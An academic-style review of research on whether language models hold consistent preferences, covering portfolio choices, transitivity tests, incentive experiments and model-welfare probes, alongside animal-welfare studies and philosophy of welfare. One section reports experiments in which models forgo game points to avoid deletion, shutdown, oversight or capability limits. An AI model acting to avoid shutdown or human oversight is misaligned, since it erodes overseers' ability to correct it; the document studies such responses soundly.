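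Buchanan and Foster described the models' attitudes to risk with the formula V = μ − βR. Here μ is the expected return, R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation, and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. Their estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The values of R are 289 and 1,421, so the riskier portfolio has the higher V if β is below about 0.005. The formula therefore predicts that Qwen will favour the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. It accounts for 89–98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps, which is good evidence that each ranks portfolios consistently.

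The models did much worse with identical portfolios. GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means it picked the same label about 99.5% of the time. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. They removed the bias from most of their other measures by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the score gaps.

Averaging over both orders can make a choice look steadier than it is. Suppose being listed first, as option A, adds 3 to a portfolio's score, and portfolio X is worth 1 more than Y. If X is first, it leads by 4 and the model picks it 98% of the time. If Y is first, Y leads by 2 and the model picks it 88% of the time. X's average lead is 1, which matches the true difference, but someone who asks once will usually get whichever portfolio is first. Buchanan and Foster report that position matters in practice only when the portfolios are nearly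 equal in value.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two also changed the models' choices, as decoys do with slime moulds and bees. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 is what a model would get if the third portfolio multiplied or divided the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other by about 15. The models usually still ranked the first two in the same order, but the strength of their preference changed.

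### Points against threats

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) found much less coherence when they asked models to trade points in a game against consequences for themselves. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its goal is to get as many as possible. If it picks 3, it also faces a penalty, such as less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In another version, picking 2 earns it free time. The researchers varied the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran each level 50 times.

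They tested eight models on all six versions, making 48 combinations. They counted a combination as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially as the level rose, either gradually or in a sharp switch, without reversing direction. Only five combinations were coherent. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually stopped taking the three points as the restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them until the chance of deletion reached 50%, while Claude 4.1 Opus gave them up at any chance of deletion above zero.

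Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off in 26 combinations. But a model that always takes the three points is still consistent. Its choices fit a ranking that puts points above everything else in the game, and the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points. The test measures how models respond to threats and rewards, not whether their choices fit a ranking.

The other 17 combinations showed what the researchers call weak trade-offs, but some of these changes were large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other as the threat of shutdown grew, and its trade-off was still classed as weak because the change was irregular. Fifty answers per level are too few for such a strict test. If a model's true chance of taking the points fell smoothly from 100% to 0%, by ten percentage points at each level, the observed share would probably still rise at least once by chance, and the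 model would fail. Five out of 48 is therefore probably an underestimate of how many combinations had an orderly response.

In an earlier version of the game, Keeling and colleagues (2024) threatened models with pain, and some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". To avoid this problem, Mikaelson and colleagues used concrete consequences, such as deletion. But a model might also avoid deletion because it has learned from stories that machines do. The researchers tested a different explanation, that models avoid shutdown so that they can earn points in later rounds. They told the models that this was the final round, and the resulting changes didn't fit that explanation. This test can't distinguish a model that is averse to deletion from one that is imitating an aversion.

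### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four kinds of comparison: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

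One test of stable preferences is strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B violated this requirement when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

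To allow for chance, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a rule under which an item is more likely to win the further its rate exceeds its opponent's. They then simulated 1,000 records from the rule. In nearly every case, the real records contained larger violations than the simulated ones. This was also true within each wording and order, so those two biases can't explain the result. The violations were fairly small, though, with A's win rate against C usually falling short by an average of 1 to 9 percentage points beyond what chance would produce.

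Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the choices. That follows only if the noise is the same for every option, and Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose we add a third outcome to the parrot and the horse, with an average utility of 0 and noise of 2. The parrot beats the horse 76% of the time, the horse beats the third outcome 60% of the time, but the parrot beats the third outcome only 69% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity even though the three average utilities form one ranking. Unequal noise might therefore explain some of the violations, but it can't explain a circle like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

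Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings and draws one of them each time it chooses. They fitted up to five rankings per model, each with some chance of a random guess, and tested the fits on pairs they had held out. In most cases, several rankings predicted the answers at least as well as a single ranking. On the runaway-car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed one, which placed saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals.

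The researchers compare a language model to a parliament, because its training text comes from millions of authors with conflicting values. On this view, a model is inconsistent because it imitates many people, each of whom may be consistent. If so, it is unclear which ranking an investigator should attribute to the model, as with the rat that draws a new ranking on each trial.

But the factual tasks show that several rankings needn't represent several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use different rankings of American cities by population. Denver, which is actually 19th, came third in rankings with a combined weight of 41% and 41st in the most common ranking. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and a model could be similarly confused about the people in a moral dilemma. Several rankings also don't explain every violation, because Gemma 4 31B broke strong stochastic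 transitivity on the moral dilemmas while needing only one ranking. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects different comparisons together.

The factual tasks raise another problem for inferring preferences from choices. A model that consistently picks the larger city ranks cities by size, but this is no evidence that it likes large cities. Similarly, a model that ranks jokes or states of the world may be reporting what it has learned about how people rate them rather than its own preferences, and the order of its answers would look the same either way.

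### How much depends on the options

GPT-4o scored perfectly on transitivity with portfolios, but only one of its six responses to threats and rewards counted as coherent, so the difference between those two results can't come only from testing different models. The options probably matter. Each portfolio has just two relevant numbers, both printed in the prompt, so any model that applies the same formula every time will be transitive. People in the runaway-car dilemmas differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, and a chooser who compares them feature by feature can easily form circular preferences, like Guala's car buyer.

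The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because models also broke strong stochastic transitivity when comparing cities by population alone. In that task, however, they had to recall the populations, so an experimenter could test whether the violations disappear when the prompt includes them.

The studies also apply different standards. Buchanan and Foster, like Mazeika and colleagues, check only whether the majority choices form a circle, while Chawla and colleagues require strong stochastic transitivity, which is stricter. Circles can therefore be rare even if violations of the stricter condition are common. Model size may matter too, since Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest circles in the largest models, while the models that Chawla and colleagues tested had at most 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Measuring how much each factor contributes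 would require testing the same models on all of these options and scoring them the same way.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a person prefers one charity to another, we might expect them to work harder when the money goes to their favourite. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes. The outcomes were policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

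The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and said a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers ran each task with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing the outcomes.

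The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage urging a model to do well, its work won 76.8% of the time against work without the passage, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved reliably. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. If preferences had an effect anything like that of direct encouragement, the experiment would have detected it.

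The result has other possible explanations. A model may not treat the sponsor's promise as real, and so have no reason to work harder even for something it wants. But the description of the outcome could affect the writing in some cases. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the model's work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor, though this could be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a sign that the model believed the promise. Most of the paired outcomes may also have been too similar, since saving lives is a good cause in any country.

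Even so, the experiment weakens the case for calling the fitted ranking a preference in the ordinary sense. On Guala's view, a preference makes choices shift systematically with costs and benefits. The models' choices between outcomes were orderly, but making the same outcomes depend on the quality of the models' work had no noticeable effect on that work.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that preferences predict some kinds of behaviour. They tested five unnamed models from two leading developers on 72 entities, chosen to cover a range of work and causes. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs and also ranked half of the entities in a single list. The ranking derived from a model's pairwise choices agreed closely with the list it gave, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean exactly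 the same order.

The researchers then asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, in separate conversations that didn't mention the earlier choices. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This consistency is impressive, but the questions are similar. A model that has learned which organisations people admire could use that knowledge to answer both "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?". The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to give its own view.

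Refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a request for advice before getting a valid answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on a choice involving their top-ranked entities, their refusals nearly always described the decision as personal, compared with only 51–61% of the time for their lowest-ranked entities. But controversy could also explain the pattern, if training has made models both rank controversial organisations low and avoid recommending them.

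The link to performance was much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no relationship. On longer, multi-step tasks, none of the five models performed noticeably better for preferred entities.

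These findings fit those of Zhou and Ackerman. The rankings predict what models say about the ranked things, including what they recommend and when they decline to answer, but have little or no effect on how well the models do unrelated work.

### What models say about their own trade-offs

A model may rank charities the same way each time and still be unable to explain how it weighs different considerations against each other. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical diagnosis. Four models received information about patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions, and in each case had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

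The right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the patient has a 20% chance of being ill, missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and deferring has a loss of 0.5, so the model should defer. If the chance of illness were 5%, ruling it out would have an expected loss of only 0.25 and would be the best choice.

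To tell costs apart from beliefs, Yamin and colleagues asked each model, in a separate conversation, how likely the patient was to be ill. They then found the costs that best explained the model's decisions, and also asked the model to state its costs. The table shows how often different sets of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, gave the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after adding its own probability to the prompt |
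|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Guessing at random among the three options would match about a third of the decisions, which is more than the costs GPT-5 Minimal stated did. All four models tended to exaggerate how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. Asking them about a specific patient didn't reliably improve their answers, although Llama's then matched 60.4% of the decisions, almost as many as its fitted costs did.

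The comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the models' decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time in some of the tests. Setting the cost of deferring near zero will predict those decisions well, but it tells us little about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

The fitted costs also depend on the probabilities that the models reported. To test whether random errors in these reports would matter, Yamin and colleagues added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average. The typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. However, a model's decisions could still rely on something quite different from the probability it reports.

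There is some evidence that they do. But when Yamin and colleagues added a model's own probability to the prompt, the model deferred less often, as if it had become more averse to deferring. The number came from the model itself, so it should not have changed the model's beliefs or values. The model probably hadn't been using that probability when it made its original decisions. If so, the aversion estimated from those decisions would reflect both the model's values and its failure to use a probability it could report.

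The researchers also tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it received more accurate probabilities. If the costs stayed the same, the predicted and actual improvements should have matched, but their correlation was −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the decisions the model made after receiving the new probabilities, so the costs had changed along with the information.

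Telling models which costs to use usually moved their fitted costs towards the requested ones, but often by too little or too much. The fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of tests for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal.

Starlings and monkeys also chose differently when they were hungrier or had just drunk a lot, but it made sense for their rankings to change because their needs had changed. Repeating a model's own estimate back to it provides no such reason. An investigator can still get consistent results by keeping the prompt fixed, but those results describe how the model decides with that prompt and may not apply when somebody words the request differently.

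## Does a preference show what a system values or what is good for it?

We learn little about a system from a ranking that changes whenever somebody rewords the question. Even if the system gives the same ranking week after week, that alone doesn't establish what it values or what is good for it, and each conclusion needs its own evidence. For example, a man who gives a kidney to a stranger may show very clearly what he values by doing something that is bad for him.

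### Choosing against one's own interest

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, explains how economists came to treat choice and self-interest as the same thing. If they infer your utility from your choices, you will appear to maximise it as long as you choose consistently, so even "a raving altruist" who donates a kidney will look self-interested.

Sen distinguishes two ways concern for others can influence a choice. If it makes you ill to know that the police are torturing a prisoner, and you try to stop them, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the knowledge doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, you act from commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes commitment as choosing something that leads to an outcome you don't subjectively prefer. An observer might see the same behaviour in both cases, although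 your own welfare depends on the result only when you act from sympathy.

Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. This is a good answer if the first boy would have chosen the small apple for the pleasure of seeing his friend enjoy the large one, but not if he would have chosen it out of politeness while wanting the large one for himself.

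According to Sen, economists expect one ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare, choices and idea of what should be done. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes him as saying that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed metarankings, which are rankings of whole sets of preferences. A smoker may choose cigarettes every day and still wish he preferred not to smoke, in which case his choices misrepresent both his values and his interests.

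### What a value should survive

A value is a standard for ranking options, so it should also apply to options that nobody has offered yet. Suppose Ravi and Helen both cycle to work rather than drive, Ravi to save money and Helen to avoid polluting the air. If their employer starts paying for petrol and parking, Ravi will probably drive, but Helen will keep cycling. If it offers them a clean electric car for £5 a day, Helen may accept and Ravi will refuse. Both preferred cycling to driving, and only a change in the costs or the means of travel could reveal that their values differed.

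A value doesn't have to decide every choice. If cycling took three hours, Helen might drive and still care about pollution. But her concern should still make her more willing to use a form of transport the less it pollutes. An investigator should therefore look for one consideration that pushes choices in the same direction at different prices, in different places and with different means. If pollution affects only how Helen chooses to get to work, she may just have a habit or be following a rule.

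Shore crabs normally hide from bright light in dark shelters. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes an experiment with two shelters, one of which delivered electric shocks. On the second trial, the crabs tended to return to the same shelter, even if they had been shocked there. On the third, those that had been shocked were more likely to try the other shelter, so they still sought to hide but changed where they did it. This may not count as a value, because nothing shows that crabs judge shelters by a standard, but the behaviour depends on more than attachment to one place.

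### How hard an animal will work

Animal-welfare researchers usually want to know what is good for an animal, and they often begin by letting it choose. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen and found no preference between them. Dawkins suggested that the hens may have found the two too similar, since both were indoors and the pen differed mainly in its size and wood-shavings floor. Hens choosing between a cage and an outdoor run clearly preferred the run, but previous experience strongly affected the choice, and hens from battery cages preferred the run only once they had got used to it.

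A simple choice doesn't show how much the difference matters. A hen might choose the run because the cage makes it miserable, or because the run is slightly nicer. Dawkins therefore made hens choose between the run and either food or companions. Researchers have also borrowed the economist's demand curve, which shows how much of something a buyer takes at each price. In a typical experiment, which Asher et al. (2009) describe, an animal has to push through a door that the experimenter makes gradually heavier, so the effort of pushing takes the place of the price.

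Suppose a rat presses a lever for food on some days and for turns in a running wheel on others. When each reward requires 10 presses, the rat earns 40 rewards of either kind. When each requires 40 presses, it earns 36 portions of food but only 10 turns in the wheel. The elasticity of demand is the change in the logarithm of the quantity divided by the change in the logarithm of the price:

- Food: ln(36/40) / ln(40/10) = −0.08
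- Wheel: ln(10/40) / ln(40/10) = −1

An elasticity close to zero means that the rat keeps eating about the same amount when food takes more work to get. Researchers would usually conclude that food matters more to the rat than the wheel does.

Asher et al. identify two assumptions behind most uses of this method. One is that the animal has a fixed amount of energy to use on getting resources. The rat in the example violates this assumption, because it makes 400 presses when food requires little work and 1,440 when it requires more. The other is that the order and size of the changes in required work make little difference. If the work increases slowly, for example, the rat may get stronger from the exercise or tired by the end.

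Experimenters can instead offer two resources at once and vary the work required for each in opposite directions. The cross-point is the pair of workloads at which the animal earns equal numbers of both rewards. If a rat earns as many food rewards at 40 presses each as turns in the wheel at 20 presses each, food is worth more work to it. *Using the cross point of demand functions to assess animal priorities* reports that this method agreed with rats' simple choices in their home environment, while the slope of a single demand curve gave a different result. But the cross-point might also depend on how the experimenter varies the workloads, which *Measuring animal preferences* (Holm, Ritz and Ladewig, 2007) investigated.

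In *The effect of housing rats in a stimulus rich versus stimulus poor environment* (Holm and Ladewig, 2007), the amount of pressing and the cross-points again gave different results. Rats in barren housing didn't press more than rats in stimulating housing, although the researchers had expected them to. The barren housing may have done the rats no harm, or it may have made them less active, and we can't tell which from the pressing.

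Individual animals may also want different things. In *The Relation Between Preference and Demand for Litter Substrates*, Harris (2006) gave six hens five-minute periods on sand or sawdust and found small preferences that varied from hen to hen. A farmer who provided the litter most hens chose might give some of them the one they liked less.

Pressing a lever 1,440 times for food is good evidence that a rat strongly wants food, but it doesn't show that the rat has any view about its welfare. We think food is good for the rat because we also know what happens to rats that don't eat. Bell (2004) therefore claims too much in *Animal Minds* by arguing that demand experiments reveal what an animal judges indispensable to its welfare.

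### What a hermit crab will risk

Animals can also show a preference by accepting danger instead of doing work. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available, because their soft bodies need the protection. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood put crabs in either a preferred or a less preferred kind of shell and gave them electric shocks every two seconds, raising the voltage each time. The crabs left the less preferred shells at an average of 14.99 volts and the preferred shells at 17.7 volts.

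In another experiment, the voltage rose by one volt every ten seconds, to a maximum of 25 volts. Elwood reports that 95% of crabs left their shells when the water had no added smell and 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal, but only 41% when it smelled of a predator. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of the water, so the crabs seem to weigh the shocks against the risk of leaving.

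The shocks also affected later behaviour. Crabs that stayed in their shells through ten weak shocks were quicker than other crabs to approach a new shell, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Similar changes appeared a day later. Elwood considers these results consistent with pain but not proof of it.

These experiments are better evidence about welfare than a choice between two similar foods, because a crab without a shell could soon die. But they measure how strongly a crab avoids shocks. Showing that the shocks feel bad takes a further argument, because a machine could weigh voltage against predator smell with a simple formula.

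### Wanting without liking

Even in animals that probably have feelings, the strength of a preference may not match the pleasure the animal gets from what it prefers. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which drives an animal towards a reward, from liking, which is its reaction when it gets one. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so an experimenter can observe liking separately from choice.

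Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that control the pursuit of rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal. Mice with a mutation that raises dopamine ran faster than normal mice towards a sweet reward but showed no more signs of liking its taste.

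In a more disturbing experiment, published in 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge stimulated part of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it an electric shock. Many of these rats became attracted to the rod and kept going back to touch it. Judging by their choices, they preferred touching the rod to staying away from it, and a demand experiment might find that they would work to reach it. But hardly anyone would conclude that the shocks were good for them.

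This evidence shows that we can't simply infer how much an animal enjoys a result from how hard it works for it. Wanting and liking may still usually occur together, since the experimenters had to interfere with the animals' brains or genes to separate them so clearly. Facial reactions are also an imperfect measure of pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sugar even after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain, and Berridge accepts that liking in his sense can be unconscious.

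### When a ranking is evidence of welfare

Hausman, who defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, denies that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her life go well. He thinks her preferences are evidence of what is good for her if she is choosing for her own benefit and judges well what will benefit her. If she picks the fish for her own dinner and knows the restaurant well, the fish will probably suit her. The kidney donor isn't choosing for his own benefit, so his choice is poor evidence that donating is good for him. Sam's choice is also poor evidence of what is good for him, because he mistook wasabi for avocado cream.

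Hausman's conditions make sense of much animal research. A hen that has never been outdoors is a poor judge of an outdoor run, so its choices are better evidence of what is good for it once it has tried the run. An animal needn't think about its own interests to meet a version of these conditions. Wild rats that liked sweet food would usually have got energy from it, so their taste for sweetness was a reliable guide to what was good for them. That taste stops being reliable when an experimenter offers saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy.

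Other philosophers think getting what you prefer is what makes you better off. On the simplest version of this preference-satisfaction view, x is better for you than y just because you rank it higher. The view respects the chooser's own standpoint and doesn't require an observer to decide what a good life is. Its defenders usually deal with mistakes like Sam's by counting only the preferences you would have if you were well informed.

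Even when a preference is well informed, satisfying it may not benefit the person who has it. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger with a serious illness and hope she recovers. You never hear of her again, but years later she does recover. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better. The simplest version of the view, on which satisfying any preference benefits the person who has it, also implies that the kidney donor can't be sacrificing his own good, since he gets what he prefers. A defender can count only preferences about a person's own life, but choices alone don't show which preferences these are. The observer then needs to know what the preferences are about as well as their order.

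A preference can also reflect a bad situation. Hens just out of battery cages might choose a cage because they know nothing else. Asking what they would prefer with more experience helps, but some experiences change what an animal wants. A hen that has lived outdoors for a year may have acquired new preferences rather than discovered what it wanted all along.

### A chooser that feels nothing

Suppose a trained model prefers writing stories to summarising reports. It makes this choice in many settings, gives up other things for it, and feels nothing. It could still have a value in the sense that applies to Helen, because a standard can guide choices across different trade-offs and means without any feeling. A firm that always rejects unsafe suppliers may have a value in the same way. Whether writing stories is good for the model is a separate question, and theories of welfare disagree about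 it.

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, would say that nothing can be good or bad for this model. On the simplest preference-satisfaction view, stories are good for it if its ranking counts as a preference. Functionalism allows the ranking to count because, as Guala explains, it doesn't identify mental states by how they feel. Someone who finds it absurd that stories are good for the model can reject this view of welfare or argue that a preference requires more than a ranking.

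The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that of all the states that move a person to act, only desires in which she finds something genuinely attractive are relevant to her welfare. Someone may go to a dull meeting out of duty without finding it attractive. A chooser that feels nothing would probably have no desires of the relevant kind, although this depends on whether attraction requires feeling.

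Hausman's view does not support inferring the model's welfare from its ranking. To treat the ranking as evidence, we would first need a reason to think that things can go well or badly for the model, and that its choices are a good guide to when they do. A theory that counts achievement or knowledge as good in itself might give us a reason, but on that theory finishing a difficult report could be better for the model than writing a story, whichever it prefers.

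### Testing a model's preferences as a guide to its welfare

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, avoid this dispute by assuming that language models might have welfare and asking how to measure it. They assume that preference satisfaction correlates with welfare, without deciding whether it constitutes welfare or only contributes to it.

Three Claude models, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, were first asked what they would like to talk about. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's stated interests, such as consciousness. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In the first ten sessions, each model could enter every room for free. In another ten, after it had read four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the room with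 its own interests but only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the last ten, it earned 2 coins for entering the room with its own interests and 20 for entering the room with criticism.

The table shows the average number of letters about the model's interests that it read in each session, against the number of critical letters.

| Model | Free entry | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
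| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 against 2.0 | 6.0 against 4.0 | 3.6 against 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 against 2.3 | 3.8 against 3.6 | 2.5 against 4.6 |

Opus 4's stated interests predicted its choices in all three conditions, though only barely when criticism paid better. Sonnet 4's preference almost disappeared when it had to pay and reversed when it could earn coins. Sonnet 3.7 showed hardly any preference for its stated interests even when entry was free. If persistence is the test, Opus 4 has the best claim to value the topics it named. But a model may name consciousness as an interest and choose letters about it only because it tends to write about consciousness.

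The coins are a weak measure of how strong a model's preference is. Each model received 200 coins before it had to pay, enough to enter the most expensive room ten times, and it could read as many letters as it liked after paying once. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend. A model that spends 20 coins may lose nothing it cares about, unlike a hermit crab, which risks its life when it leaves its shell.

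The rewards also produced behaviour that is hard to interpret as a sign of welfare. Sonnet 3.7 kept entering and leaving the room with criticism after it had stopped reading letters, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. On the simplest preference-satisfaction view, it may have been doing well. It may equally have been stuck in a loop, or treating the coin total as something it was supposed to increase.

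In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung adapted a psychological questionnaire with 42 statements about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. They asked the three Claude models and an open-source model, Hermes 3, how strongly they agreed with each statement. They then repeated the questions with irrelevant changes, such as telling the model to put a flower after every word. These changes generally altered the answers, although some patterns remained consistent. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that they don't know whether their methods measure welfare.

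They also found that many other models refused to answer such questions, which they attribute to training that discourages models from saying they have feelings. A model rewarded for denying that it has feelings will deny them whether or not it has any. Rewarding it for saying that it suffers would make its complaints equally uninformative.
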